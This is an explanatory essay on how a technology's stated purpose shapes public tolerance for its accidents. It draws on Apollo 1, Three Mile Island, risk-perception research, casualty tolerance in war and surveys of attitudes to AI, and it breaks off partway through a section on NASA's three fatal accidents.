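# How Stated Purpose Shapes Public Tolerance for Accidents from Advanced AI

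## What it means for an accident to stop a program

Public tolerance for technological accidents is a society's willingness to let a technology continue after it has harmed people. It varies widely, and the number of victims explains only part of the variation. The technology's purpose may explain some of the rest. People might forgive deaths in an effort to reach the Moon or cure a disease that they would not forgive in an effort to make electricity cheaper. Whether purpose affects tolerance is now also a question for advanced artificial intelligence, whose developers also justify its risks by its purpose.

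Two American accidents show how much reactions can differ. On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, who were preparing for the first crewed flight of the Moon program. NASA's head, James Webb, said the tragedy was "not going to be permitted to stop the program", as quoted in NASA's *55 Years Ago*. American astronauts flew again 21 months later, according to Astronomy's *Oct. 11, 1968* (2025). On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal regulator found no detectable health effects on workers or the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Yet many people remember the accident as the end of an era. The think tank Brookings (2016) counted nearly 100 reactor orders cancelled after the accident and called the following decades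 devastating for the industry.

### Purpose and tolerance

A program is an organized effort to build or use a technology, such as Apollo, a country's reactors or a company's AI models. Its stated purpose is what its sponsors publicly say it is for, which may differ from their real motive. For example, Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, argued that the United States went ahead with Apollo "for hard-edged political reasons", mostly to do with the Cold War, in which spaceflight stood in for military confrontation.

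The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) defines accepting a risk as taking it pretty well as it is. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. A program can therefore lose tolerance if people stop believing in its benefits or stop believing that its risks are properly controlled, and a good purpose helps only with belief in the benefits.

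HSE was writing about risks before they cause harm. After an accident, tolerance means the public and its representatives are willing to let the program continue even though it has done harm. The two do not always agree.

### Opinion and decision

Apollo was not very popular, although it is the standard example of a popular program. Launius reviewed the polls and found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think it worth the cost. The one exception was a poll taken around the first landing in July 1969, when only 53% thought the result justified the expense. In a Harris poll from 1967, the year of the fire, 46% opposed landing a man on the Moon and 43% supported it, HuffPost reported. Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on the wording of the question. Still, these polls give no sign that the public was demanding that NASA press on. The active support of political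 leaders and the acquiescence of everyone else were enough to keep Apollo going.

Utility executives turned away from nuclear power before the public did. Orders for new reactors fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Yet just before the Three Mile Island accident, supporters of building more plants still outnumbered opponents by 53% to 29%, in a Cambridge poll that The Wilson Quarterly cited in the mid-1980s. After the accident, opponents became a majority for the first time. In a later Cambridge poll, about 60% opposed new plants, but 54% thought the country should keep using nuclear energy.

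Public opinion on AI is currently more cautious than policy. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten US voters favored careful development over rapid advancement, with little agreement on who should regulate it. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered an Annenberg survey in which nearly two-thirds of respondents, in both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate the technology. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after improving for two years. A fatal accident would therefore occur when the public already wants more control over AI, though the nuclear polls suggest that this should not be read as a wish to stop its development.

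People usually fight over what an accident means before a decision is made. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation*, call this a framing contest, in which officials and their critics each try to escape blame and to interpret the event to support policies they already favored. A stated purpose is useful in such a contest, and Webb used Apollo's immediately.

### Five outcomes

This section sorts what happens to a program after an accident into five steps, from mildest to most severe, because "stopped" and "survived" are too crude. Most of the examples come from AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of alarming events in the history of other technologies.

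1. No change. Some people suspect that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The suspicion led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research, but to no significant change in policy.
2. Pause and return. The program stops for a time and resumes in much the same form. The catalogue contains no clean example.
3. Return under tighter rules. Apollo belongs here, since NASA redesigned the hatch, restricted flammable materials and set up a separate safety office before anyone flew.
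4. Restriction to some uses. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the United States barred some tankers from the Alaskan sound where it happened. It also required double hulls, so this case has a foot in step three.
5. Halt. The program does not come back in its earlier form. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and a referendum.

Whether an accident stopped a program depends on what one counts as the program. At Three Mile Island, the damaged reactor never ran again, but its undamaged neighbor restarted in 1985 and supplied power until 2019, according to Physics Today. The national fleet kept operating under much stricter supervision and grew from 86 plants in the mid-1980s, according to The Wilson Quarterly, to a later count of 104 in NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Only the building of new plants more or less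 stopped. A writer who calls the accident the end of nuclear power and one who calls it a regulatory success may both be right, because they may be describing different programs.

Whether an accident seems to have stopped a program also depends on when one looks. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and later reopened some, so an observer in 2012 could have concluded that the accident had stopped the program.

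### Five candidate explanations

The catalogue also shows that the amount of harm is a poor predictor of the response. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, though it had little to do with such crops. The pandemic killed millions, yet whatever its origin, the rules for virus research changed little. AI Impacts says it is less sure of some entries than of others, and these two are debatable. But something besides the death toll must influence the response, and there are five main candidates.

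One factor in whether an accident stops a program is the program's stated purpose. In *How Much New-Tech Transportation Death Will We Tolerate?*, a 2018 article in The Drive, spaceflight analyst Marco Cáceres argued that people would need to see practical benefits from commercial spaceflight, and that its leaders had not shown what it would do for anyone beyond "a few wealthy adventure seekers".

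Public tolerance also depends on who bears the risk. HSE estimated that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, and people still climb. The agency noted that the public demands very low levels of risk when the risk is involuntary and comes from other people's activities. Astronauts are closer to the climbers. A bystander, meaning someone harmed by a program who neither joined it nor agreed to its risk, is like a family living near a reactor.

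Institutional trust is the belief that the people running or regulating a program are competent, honest and on the public's side. People can doubt one of these qualities without doubting the others. An agency may look incompetent because it was honest about an accident, or competent because it hid one.

The quality of the investigation is a fourth candidate. A good inquiry is independent, well informed, fast and public, and it finds a cause that someone can fix. Few inquiries meet all of these criteria. NASA's board on the Apollo 1 fire met the day after the fire and published 3,000 pages in ten weeks, but it was not fully independent, because its chairman ran a NASA research center. According to The Drive's article, faith in investigations tempered the public reaction to the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. That judgment is plausible, but it is the journalist's own and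 isn't based on a poll.

The last consideration is what alternatives were available and who stood to gain from them. Apollo had no substitute if the aim was to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. American utilities in 1979 were in the opposite position. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7% a year to about 3%. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% spare capacity, and they had at least 30% from 1975 on. Interest rates were rising toward 20%. Companies that cancelled reactors in those years often no longer needed them.

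### What famous cases can prove

Apollo 1 and Three Mile Island differ on all five counts. Apollo had a grand national purpose, volunteers in the capsule, an admired agency, a quick inquiry and no substitute. The nuclear industry sold electricity, frightened people who lived near its plants, and competed with other sources of power. Any of these differences could explain why the outcomes differed, so comparing the two cases cannot show which ones did.

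Adding cases is of limited help in separating the effects of the five factors. Even if each factor could only be favorable or unfavorable, there would be 32 combinations, and the AI Impacts catalogue has a dozen entries, one of which is extreme weather in general. The entries also aren't a fair sample. They were included because activists used them or because policy changed afterwards, and an accident that killed several people but led to nothing is unlikely to appear on any such list. The factors also tend to occur together. For example, a program with an inspiring purpose tends to attract volunteers and political allies.

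The hardest problem in judging whether an accident stopped a program is that nobody can see what would have happened without it. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) found that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The Wilson Quarterly's count over a shorter period is similar, with 40 orders cancelled in the four years before the accident and 61 since. The Brookings figure of nearly 100 cancellations afterwards looks high by comparison. US utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Costs also rose and projects fell behind schedule in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

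Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together affected new orders more than the accident did, and that each cause's exact share will probably never be known. Their evidence is strong on timing but weaker on the plants already under construction in 1979, where they agree that the new safety rules added cost and delay. The evidence suggests that the accident transformed regulation and public opinion, but that the industry was already in decline.

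Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing several accidents within a single agency, which holds some of the factors steady. They can also run an experiment that changes only the stated purpose, but they would then be asking people about hypothetical deaths.

### From reactors to AI

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "Frontier AI" usually means highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). An AI agent carries out many-step tasks on computers with little human direction. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent gets a goal, such as fixing a fault in a company's software, and then runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step,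 perhaps for hours. A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system's behavior causes deaths or major damage, or comes close. A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a much larger danger.

People disagree about whether reactors and rockets are any guide to such systems. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collected the objections. One is that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military hardware. Others are that AI is software, which is hard to detect and inspect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions do. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz answers that even a loose analogy can be useful, because it supplies concepts and shows what is unlikely to work.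 This defense is reasonable, but it only supports using old accidents to find out which factors to look for. It doesn't justify predicting that AI will follow the same course as Apollo or the reactors.

Arnold and Toner (2021) observed in *AI Accidents* that AI, unlike the space shuttle or nuclear plants, will be pervasive throughout society. They meant that it would have endless opportunities to go wrong, but being pervasive also makes AI harder to halt. NASA could keep its astronauts on the ground, and the NRC can post inspectors at every plant. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but if it has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people can keep running their copies.

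## How a stated purpose changes the deaths people accept

People generally put up with more danger from a technology that they think does more good, but how much more is hard to say. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, was the first influential attempt to put a number on it. Starr studied the risks people had already accepted rather than asking what they would accept. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and mining with estimates of what each was worth in money. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences. It assumes that a society has had time to adjust its technologies, so the number of deaths they still cause is one the society is willing to accept.

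### Starr's formula

Starr reached two numerical results, which Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote in full. The first is that the acceptability of a risk is "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits (real or imagined)". The second is that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Written as a formula, the first result is

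R = k × B³

where R is the accepted yearly risk of death, B is the yearly benefit per person and k is a constant. For voluntary activities, k is about 1,000 times as large.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology gives each person $200 a year in benefits and that people who have no choice about the risk accept one death a year per million people. On Starr's figures, the accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so if the benefit doubles to $400, they should accept eight deaths per million. People would accept 1,000 deaths per million from a voluntary activity worth $200, but they would accept that rate from the imposed technology only if its benefit reached $2,000, since ten cubed is 1,000. A program that endangers bystanders would therefore need to be worth ten times as much as one that endangers only volunteers for people to tolerate the same death rate.

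The words "real or imagined" make the formula relevant to stated purpose. If belief in a benefit is enough, sponsors can get people to accept more risk by describing their purpose persuasively, without making the technology more useful.

Otway and Cohen tested the formula on Starr's own data, and it did not hold up well. Part of the evidence for the cube came from miners, whose wages rose with the danger of the job. Miners in safe jobs also get paid, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, a typical wage for the basic work in 1967, to isolate the pay for danger. The relation between risk and pay then became roughly linear. They also noted that large coal mines paid better than small ones even though small ones had more accidents, so something other than danger was setting wages.

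Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen dropped that point, fitted new curves and got very different results.

| Data | Power of benefit | Change in accepted risk if benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
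| Starr's rule | 3 | 8 times |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | about 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | about 6 | 64 times |
| Miners' pay for danger | about 1 | 2 times |

The two refitted curves for everyday activities also cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 separates voluntary from involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen wrote that with so few points, moving one changes the curve, and that the data did not really justify fitting curves at all. They did not offer their own exponents as better ones.

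Starr's data points also shift easily with how benefit is measured. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national output would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the sales value of the utility industry instead and got about $100. Neither figure is obviously wrong. But under Starr's rule that accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit, this tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in accepted risk, as large as the gap he found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

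Accident records are also a limited guide to what people accept because they show actual risks, while people respond to the risks and benefits they perceive. The records also leave out motives that nobody has assigned a monetary value. Otway and Cohen observed that people often take risks for social reasons such as prestige, which mattered a good deal to Apollo. A society may also live with deaths that it never had a real chance to refuse.

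Starr claimed less for the formula than many later users did. Writing in 1970 to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticized the paper in a newspaper column, Starr stressed that the analysis was "approximate and exploratory" and denied trying to set how much risk society ought to accept. It remains plausible that people tolerate more risk when the benefit is greater, but the work gives no usable estimate of how much more.

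### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, all members of the Oregon League of Women Voters or their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with almost the same instructions in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

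In both versions, some participants scored each item's total benefit to society and others scored its risk of death. The lowest item got a 10, and an item that seemed twice as beneficial or risky got a 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. The acceptable level of risk is the perceived risk divided by that number. In the later study, motor vehicles had a risk score of 50 and participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

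Fischhoff and Slovic's group found that acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, but only loosely. The correlation was 0.42 when they used the safety judgments of people who had scored risks, and 0.31 when they used those of people who had scored benefits. Squared, these correlations mean that only about 18% and 10% of the variation in acceptable risk goes along with perceived benefit, so most of it has some other source, even in a study that supports Starr.

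Fox-Glassman and Weber could not reproduce even this. In August 2013 they recruited American adults online and kept the answers of 75. The two correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. Careless answers are an unlikely explanation, since the participants ranked the 30 items much as the Oregon group had (a correlation of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks). But they were more accepting of existing risks, calling 66% of them acceptable as they stood, compared with 40% in 1978.

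That shift makes the acceptable-risk score difficult to interpret. If someone is content with a risk, their acceptable level equals the level they perceive. Handguns therefore had an acceptable risk of about 68 and vaccinations about 12, although participants gave vaccinations a benefit score of 70 and handguns 26. The gap probably arose because participants were used to the danger of guns and didn't expect it to change, not because Americans will accept more deaths for guns than for vaccines. This seriously limits the score's usefulness for a new technology, which nobody is used to yet.

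The other main finding of 1978, that perceptions of risk fall along two dimensions, did replicate. The dimensions are dread (catastrophic, uncontrollable, likely to be fatal) and unknown risk (new, delayed, poorly understood). In 2013 nuclear power scored 58 for benefit, almost the same as motor vehicles at 60. But nuclear power scored 5.3 on a seven-point scale of dread, while motor vehicles scored 2.6. People can consider two technologies about equally useful and still feel quite differently about the deaths they cause.

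### Why a good purpose makes a technology seem safer

Experiments conducted after Starr's work suggest that believing in a technology's benefits makes it seem less dangerous. Starr's account separates the two judgments, so that a person first works out how dangerous a technology is and then asks whether the benefit is worth the risk.

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that people who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, while people who disliked it did the reverse. This is odd because actual risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together. Society tends to forbid things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain are mostly useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from an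 overall good or bad feeling about it. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, after the psychological term for such a feeling.

Their first experiment tested the effect of time pressure, which should weaken the pattern if it came from careful weighing and strengthen it if it came from a quick feeling. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, and about half of the students had a 5.2-second time limit. The average correlation between one person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was clearer across different people's ratings of the same item, where the average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

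The second experiment bears more directly on stated purpose because it changed what people were told. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student got texts of only one kind, arguing for high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for instance, described freedom from oil imports and an almost unlimited supply of electricity, and did not discuss safety.

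Each of the three high-benefit texts lowered perceived risk on average. Information about risk also changed judgments of benefit. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained no information about benefits. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the correlation between the change in perceived risk and the change in perceived benefit was −0.75. The two exceptions to this inverse pattern were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives, which did not make the technology seem riskier.

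The correlation of −0.75 describes twelve averages, and individual students were much less predictable. The text changed the judgment it was aimed at in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. In those cases, the other judgment moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. So a description of benefits makes a technology seem somewhat safer to some people. The effect looks real, since the replication *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* found it in two larger studies with a stricter analysis.

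The texts also used the same accident to support opposite views of the risk. The high-risk text cited Three Mile Island as an illustration of the dangers of nuclear power, while the low-risk text described it as the most serious nuclear accident in US history and said it had harmed nobody's health.

If Finucane and colleagues are right, a good purpose protects a program in two ways. People will accept more danger for its sake, as Starr supposed, and they will also see less danger. The second effect is probably more fragile. An accident is vivid evidence of risk, and the same mental shortcut that made the technology seem safe because it was useful can then make it seem less useful. This is an inference from the mechanism, since nobody in these experiments had just lived through an accident.

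### One technology, two purposes

A better test of purpose than comparing different technologies is to take one technology and change what it is for.

Genetic engineering offers a close comparison. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (George Gaskell and colleagues, 1997) analyzed a survey that asked people across the European Union whether several uses of it were useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage them. Respondents were considerably more favorable to making medicines with modified bacteria than to modifying food. They would accept some risk from a use they considered valuable and morally sound, but they rarely supported one they considered useless, even if it seemed safe.

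But many respondents objected to one medical use, breeding modified animals to provide organs for human transplants. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that moral doubts acted as a veto, regardless of how useful or risky people thought a technology was. A good purpose seems to make people more willing to accept danger but does little to overcome moral objections.

Medicine and food also differ in who carries the risk and what the alternatives are. A patient usually chooses a medicine, on a doctor's advice, and can weigh the side effects against the illness. Modified food could reach everyone, including people who had not chosen it, and shoppers could see little benefit to themselves when ordinary food was available. Some of what looks like the effect of purpose must come from these differences.

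Nuclear power allows a clearer comparison because the same reactor can be built to limit climate change or to sell electricity. *Climate change or nuclear power—No thanks!* (2008), by Nick Pidgeon, Irene Lorenzoni and Wouter Poortinga, reported a British survey of about 1,500 people. More respondents were prepared to accept nuclear power when the question presented it as a way to tackle climate change. However, they did not like it any better, and most preferred renewable energy when given the choice. Researchers in this group described the attitude as "reluctant acceptance".

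A technology that people accept only reluctantly can easily lose their support after an accident. They still consider it dangerous, but tolerate it because they think another problem, such as climate change, is worse. Even when the problem is that serious, they lose their reason to accept the technology if a cheaper or safer solution makes it seem unnecessary. Finucane and colleagues had used a similar argument in their low-benefit text, which described nuclear power as a minor source of electricity that alternatives such as solar power, wind and energy conservation could replace.

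### Purpose and casualties in war

Research on war measures both deaths and opinions, whereas Starr only counted deaths and the later studies only asked for opinions. Governments state the purpose of a war, the public sees the deaths accumulate, and pollsters ask the same question month after month. Soldiers aren't bystanders, and patriotism has no close equivalent for a power station, but researchers have measured how many deaths people will accept for a purpose more directly in war than anywhere else.

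In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties increased tenfold. Early casualties therefore reduced support more than the same number of later ones. If 60% supported a war at 1,000 casualties, about 45% would support it at 10,000 and 30% at 100,000.

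Mueller's curve is weak evidence that purpose matters little, because the two wars that followed much the same path also had similar purposes. In each, the United States said it was defending an Asian ally against a communist attack, so comparing them could hardly have revealed an effect of purpose. And because total casualties can only go up, any decline in support over time would appear to follow them, even if its cause was something else, such as boredom or disillusionment.

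In *The Pretty Prudent Public* (1992), Bruce Jentleson compared a wider range of cases, sorting American uses of force after Vietnam by their "principal policy objective." Americans were more willing to use force to restrain a government that was attacking others than to change who governed another country. A later article he wrote with Rebecca Britton added humanitarian missions, which the public also tended to support. On this view, the public's tolerance for casualties depends partly on the purpose of the mission.

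These purposes also differ in how achievable they are. Pushing an army back over a border has a visible end, which remaking another country's politics often lacks. So a poll respondent who rejects the second kind of mission may think its purpose is bad or that it won't work.

In a survey from 1998 and 1999, discussed in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked Americans to name the highest number of US military deaths that would be acceptable in each of three hypothetical missions. The general public's average answer was about 6,900 to stabilize a democratic government in Congo, 20,200 to defend Taiwan against China, and 29,900 to prevent Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The average varied by a factor of a little more than four depending on the mission's purpose.

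Senior military officers drew much sharper distinctions. On average, they would accept about 280 deaths for Congo and 17,400 for Taiwan, roughly 60 times as many. Officers may care more about the national interest, or they may know more about fighting. A war with China would kill more Americans than a peacekeeping operation in Congo, and some respondents may have estimated how many would die instead of how many deaths they would accept. Averages like these also depend heavily on the few people who give very large numbers. So the figures are good evidence that purpose changes tolerance, but they don't reliably show by how much.

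### Whether purpose or success matters more

*Success Matters* (2005), by Gelpi, Feaver and Jason Reifler, examined polls taken as real casualties rose in the Iraq War. Respondents said whether the United States had been right to go to war, whether it was likely to succeed, and how many deaths they would tolerate. Those who thought the war was right tended to tolerate more deaths, as did those who expected success, but expecting success mattered more. The researchers explain this by saying that people can regard deaths as a sacrifice if they achieve something, but see deaths in a lost cause as wasted, however noble the cause.

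Adam Berinsky and James Druckman replied in 2007 that supporting a war might lead people to say it will succeed, rather than the reverse. People who support a war for other reasons, such as loyalty to the president's party, have a motive to tell a pollster that it is going well. This objection closely resembles the affect heuristic, in which a single feeling about a technology can produce a person's answers about both its risk and its benefit. A single feeling about a war could likewise produce a person's answers about whether it is right, whether it will succeed and how many deaths are acceptable. Researchers cannot easily rule this out when they poll the same people on all of these questions at the same time.

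The objection applies to purpose as much as to success, since believing the war was right could equally result from supporting it. It weakens the ranking of the two factors more than the case that either matters. Richard Eichenberg's *Victory Has Many Friends* (2005) reviewed polls on American uses of force since the early 1980s and found that both the objective and the outcome mattered.

It may also be a mistake to rank the value of a goal above or below the chance of reaching it. The expected benefit of a war or a program is the two multiplied together. A 50% chance of something worth 100 is as good as a certainty of something worth 50, and if either number is close to zero, the other hardly matters. So neither a valuable goal that nobody thinks achievable nor an easy but pointless one will justify many deaths.

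If this is right, an accident hurts a program mainly by making people think it is less likely to succeed. The Apollo fire gave people a reason to doubt that NASA could reach the Moon, but it did not make the Moon less worth reaching. Sponsors who respond to an accident by repeating how important their goal is are therefore addressing a doubt that few people have. Evidence that the program still works would be more useful.

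### Weighing AI's benefits against its risks

AI suits this kind of research because a single technology serves many purposes. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany, using 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, from raising living standards to regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

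Perceived benefit influenced overall value more than perceived risk did, with weights of 0.71 and −0.50. The perceived likelihood of a development had no significant effect. Together, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in value, partly because the questions overlap. Someone who has just called a development useful and safe is almost certain to call it positive. The larger weight on benefit is still what one would expect if purpose matters. It did not come from enthusiasm for AI, since respondents often saw developments as having high risks, limited benefits and low overall value.

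A medical purpose made people more tolerant of genetic engineering and seems the purpose most likely to do the same for AI, but the earlier research that Brauner and colleagues review is divided. In one study, people tended to see AI in healthcare as more beneficial than AI in other fields, and in another they saw medical AI as particularly risky. Both could be true, because an important purpose often puts the technology where its mistakes do the most harm. People who appreciate how a diagnostic system could help them may also realize the harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

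The people who build AI seem to weigh risk against benefit differently from everyone else. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judged the same 71 scenarios. The experts expected more of the scenarios to happen, saw lower risks and greater benefits in them, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. So even if the two groups agreed on the size of a risk and a benefit, the experts would be more willing to go ahead. Developers who rely on their own sense of what a purpose justifies will probably overestimate how much the public will forgive.

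The two groups judged AI that makes medical diagnoses similarly and largely agreed about criminal uses of AI, but they differed more on AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) described two legal uses of generative AI to a representative sample of 488 Germans. One was a chatbot that answers a citizen's legal questions, and the other was a system that reads the documents from both sides of a dispute and proposes a settlement.

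Kieslich and colleagues asked people to explain how they weighed the risks against the benefits, which rating scales can't show. Respondents named many of both and made fairly complex trade-offs between them. For example, a person may worry that AI will bias legal decisions and still welcome it because it would make legal advice cheaper. Answers like this suggest that the affect heuristic doesn't fully explain people's views, since people given time and a concrete case can judge a benefit and a risk separately.

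None of these three studies describes an AI system that has already killed someone. They concern AI that might do harm, so they measure how much a stated purpose raises tolerance in advance, and the war research gives reason to think that this changes once deaths begin. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same account of a fatal AI error and varying only the system's purpose, such as diagnosing cancer or selling advertisements. Researchers would need to ask separately whether respondents still expected the system to work, or the results would be open to the same dispute as the research on Iraq. They would also need to ask whether respondents believed the stated purpose, since a purpose that people distrust may do a company more harm than good.

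## Three fatal accidents at NASA as its mission changed

NASA has lost three crews in its spacecraft. A fire killed three astronauts in 1967, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in 1986, killing seven, and the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way home in 2003, killing another seven. All 17 were volunteers in the same agency's program, and *Columbia*'s falling wreckage hit nobody on the ground, so the three accidents are easier to compare with each other than with a reactor accident. NASA's stated purpose for spaceflight changed between the accidents, so if purpose strongly affects tolerance, the reactions should have differed.

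| | Apollo 1 | *Challenger* | *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 27, 1967 | January 28, 1986 | February 1, 2003 |
| Stated purpose | Reach the Moon by the end of the decade | Routine access to space | Build a space station and do research |
| Pause in crewed flights | 20½ months | 32 months | Almost 30 months |
| Who set up the inquiry | NASA | The President | NASA, with outside members |
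| Outcome, from 1 (no change) to 5 (halt) | 3, tighter rules | 4, restricted uses | 3, then 5 for the Shuttle |

### Apollo 1 and the deadline

In 1961 President John Kennedy gave Apollo its purpose and its deadline when he asked the country to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before the decade was out. In private, he cared more about beating the Russians than about reaching the Moon. Launius quotes a White House recording from November 1962 in which Kennedy told James Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that the only justification for the cost was to get there on that schedule, ahead of the Russians.

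The fire broke out during a rehearsal on the launch pad, in a sealed cabin filled with pure oxygen. It used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds, but the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), NASA had not classified the test as hazardous. Earlier spacecraft had spent hundreds of hours filled with pure oxygen without a fire, and the committee concluded that this record had made everyone complacent.

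The crew's commander, Gus Grissom, is widely quoted as saying that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life" and that an accident should not delay the program. The Space Race, a history website, places the remark at a press conference. After the fire, George Miller, the chairman of the House space committee, made the same argument on the dead men's behalf, saying he was certain they would be the first to urge the program on, according to Time's *To Strive, To Seek, To Find, And Not To Yield*.

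NASA investigated itself after the fire. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, six of the review board's eight members worked for the agency, and many reporters predicted that the full story would never come out. The Senate committee nevertheless judged the board objective, mainly because its findings were so critical of NASA. The board never determined for certain what started the fire, though it thought an electrical arc was most likely. It could still recommend a remedy, because a cabin with little flammable material and a hatch that opens quickly are safer whatever starts a fire.

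A different document, which NASA had not disclosed to Congress, did more damage to trust. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of Apollo, had led a scathing review of North American Aviation, the company building the spacecraft. A month after the fire, Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review at a hearing, and NASA officials answered with statements such as "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." Mondale had not seen the review and was relying on a reporter's tip, he recalled in a 1999 interview published in The Space Review's *When Senator Walter Mondale went to the Moon*. The committee eventually got a copy through unofficial channels. Officials then suggested that it was only a set of notes, although Mondale pointed out that it was called a report at least ten times in its own text.

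According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the review had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had failed to keep Congress informed. Two other senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, wrote that the agency had forfeited public and congressional trust. Yet none of the three wanted to end Apollo. Mondale said in the interview that the Moon program was a good idea and that exposing its problems had made it safer. The senators distrusted NASA's managers but did not oppose their goal, which is the best evidence from 1967 that the program's purpose protected it.

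The rivalry with Russia protected Apollo in Congress more than among the public. In a 1965 poll, only 4% of people put reaching the Moon before Russia among their top three government priorities, according to The New Atlantis. In the 1967 Harris poll, 54% said the space program was not worth $4 billion a year, and 60% said they would oppose continuing it at the same rate if the Russians were not in space, HuffPost reported. Comparing the two answers suggests that about 6% of the public supported the program only because of the rivalry. The true figure may be higher, because only the first question mentioned the cost, and mentioning cost tends to lower support.

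No poll shows a sharp turn against Apollo after the fire. Launius found that the share of Americans who wanted to cut the space budget rose slowly, from a third in the summer of 1965 to 40% three and a half years later, and the Vietnam War could explain that rise as easily as the accident. Success may have raised support, which was highest around Apollo 8, the mission that carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. Even then, according to Scientific American, the share who wanted to do more in space only matched the share who wanted to do less, at about 30% each.

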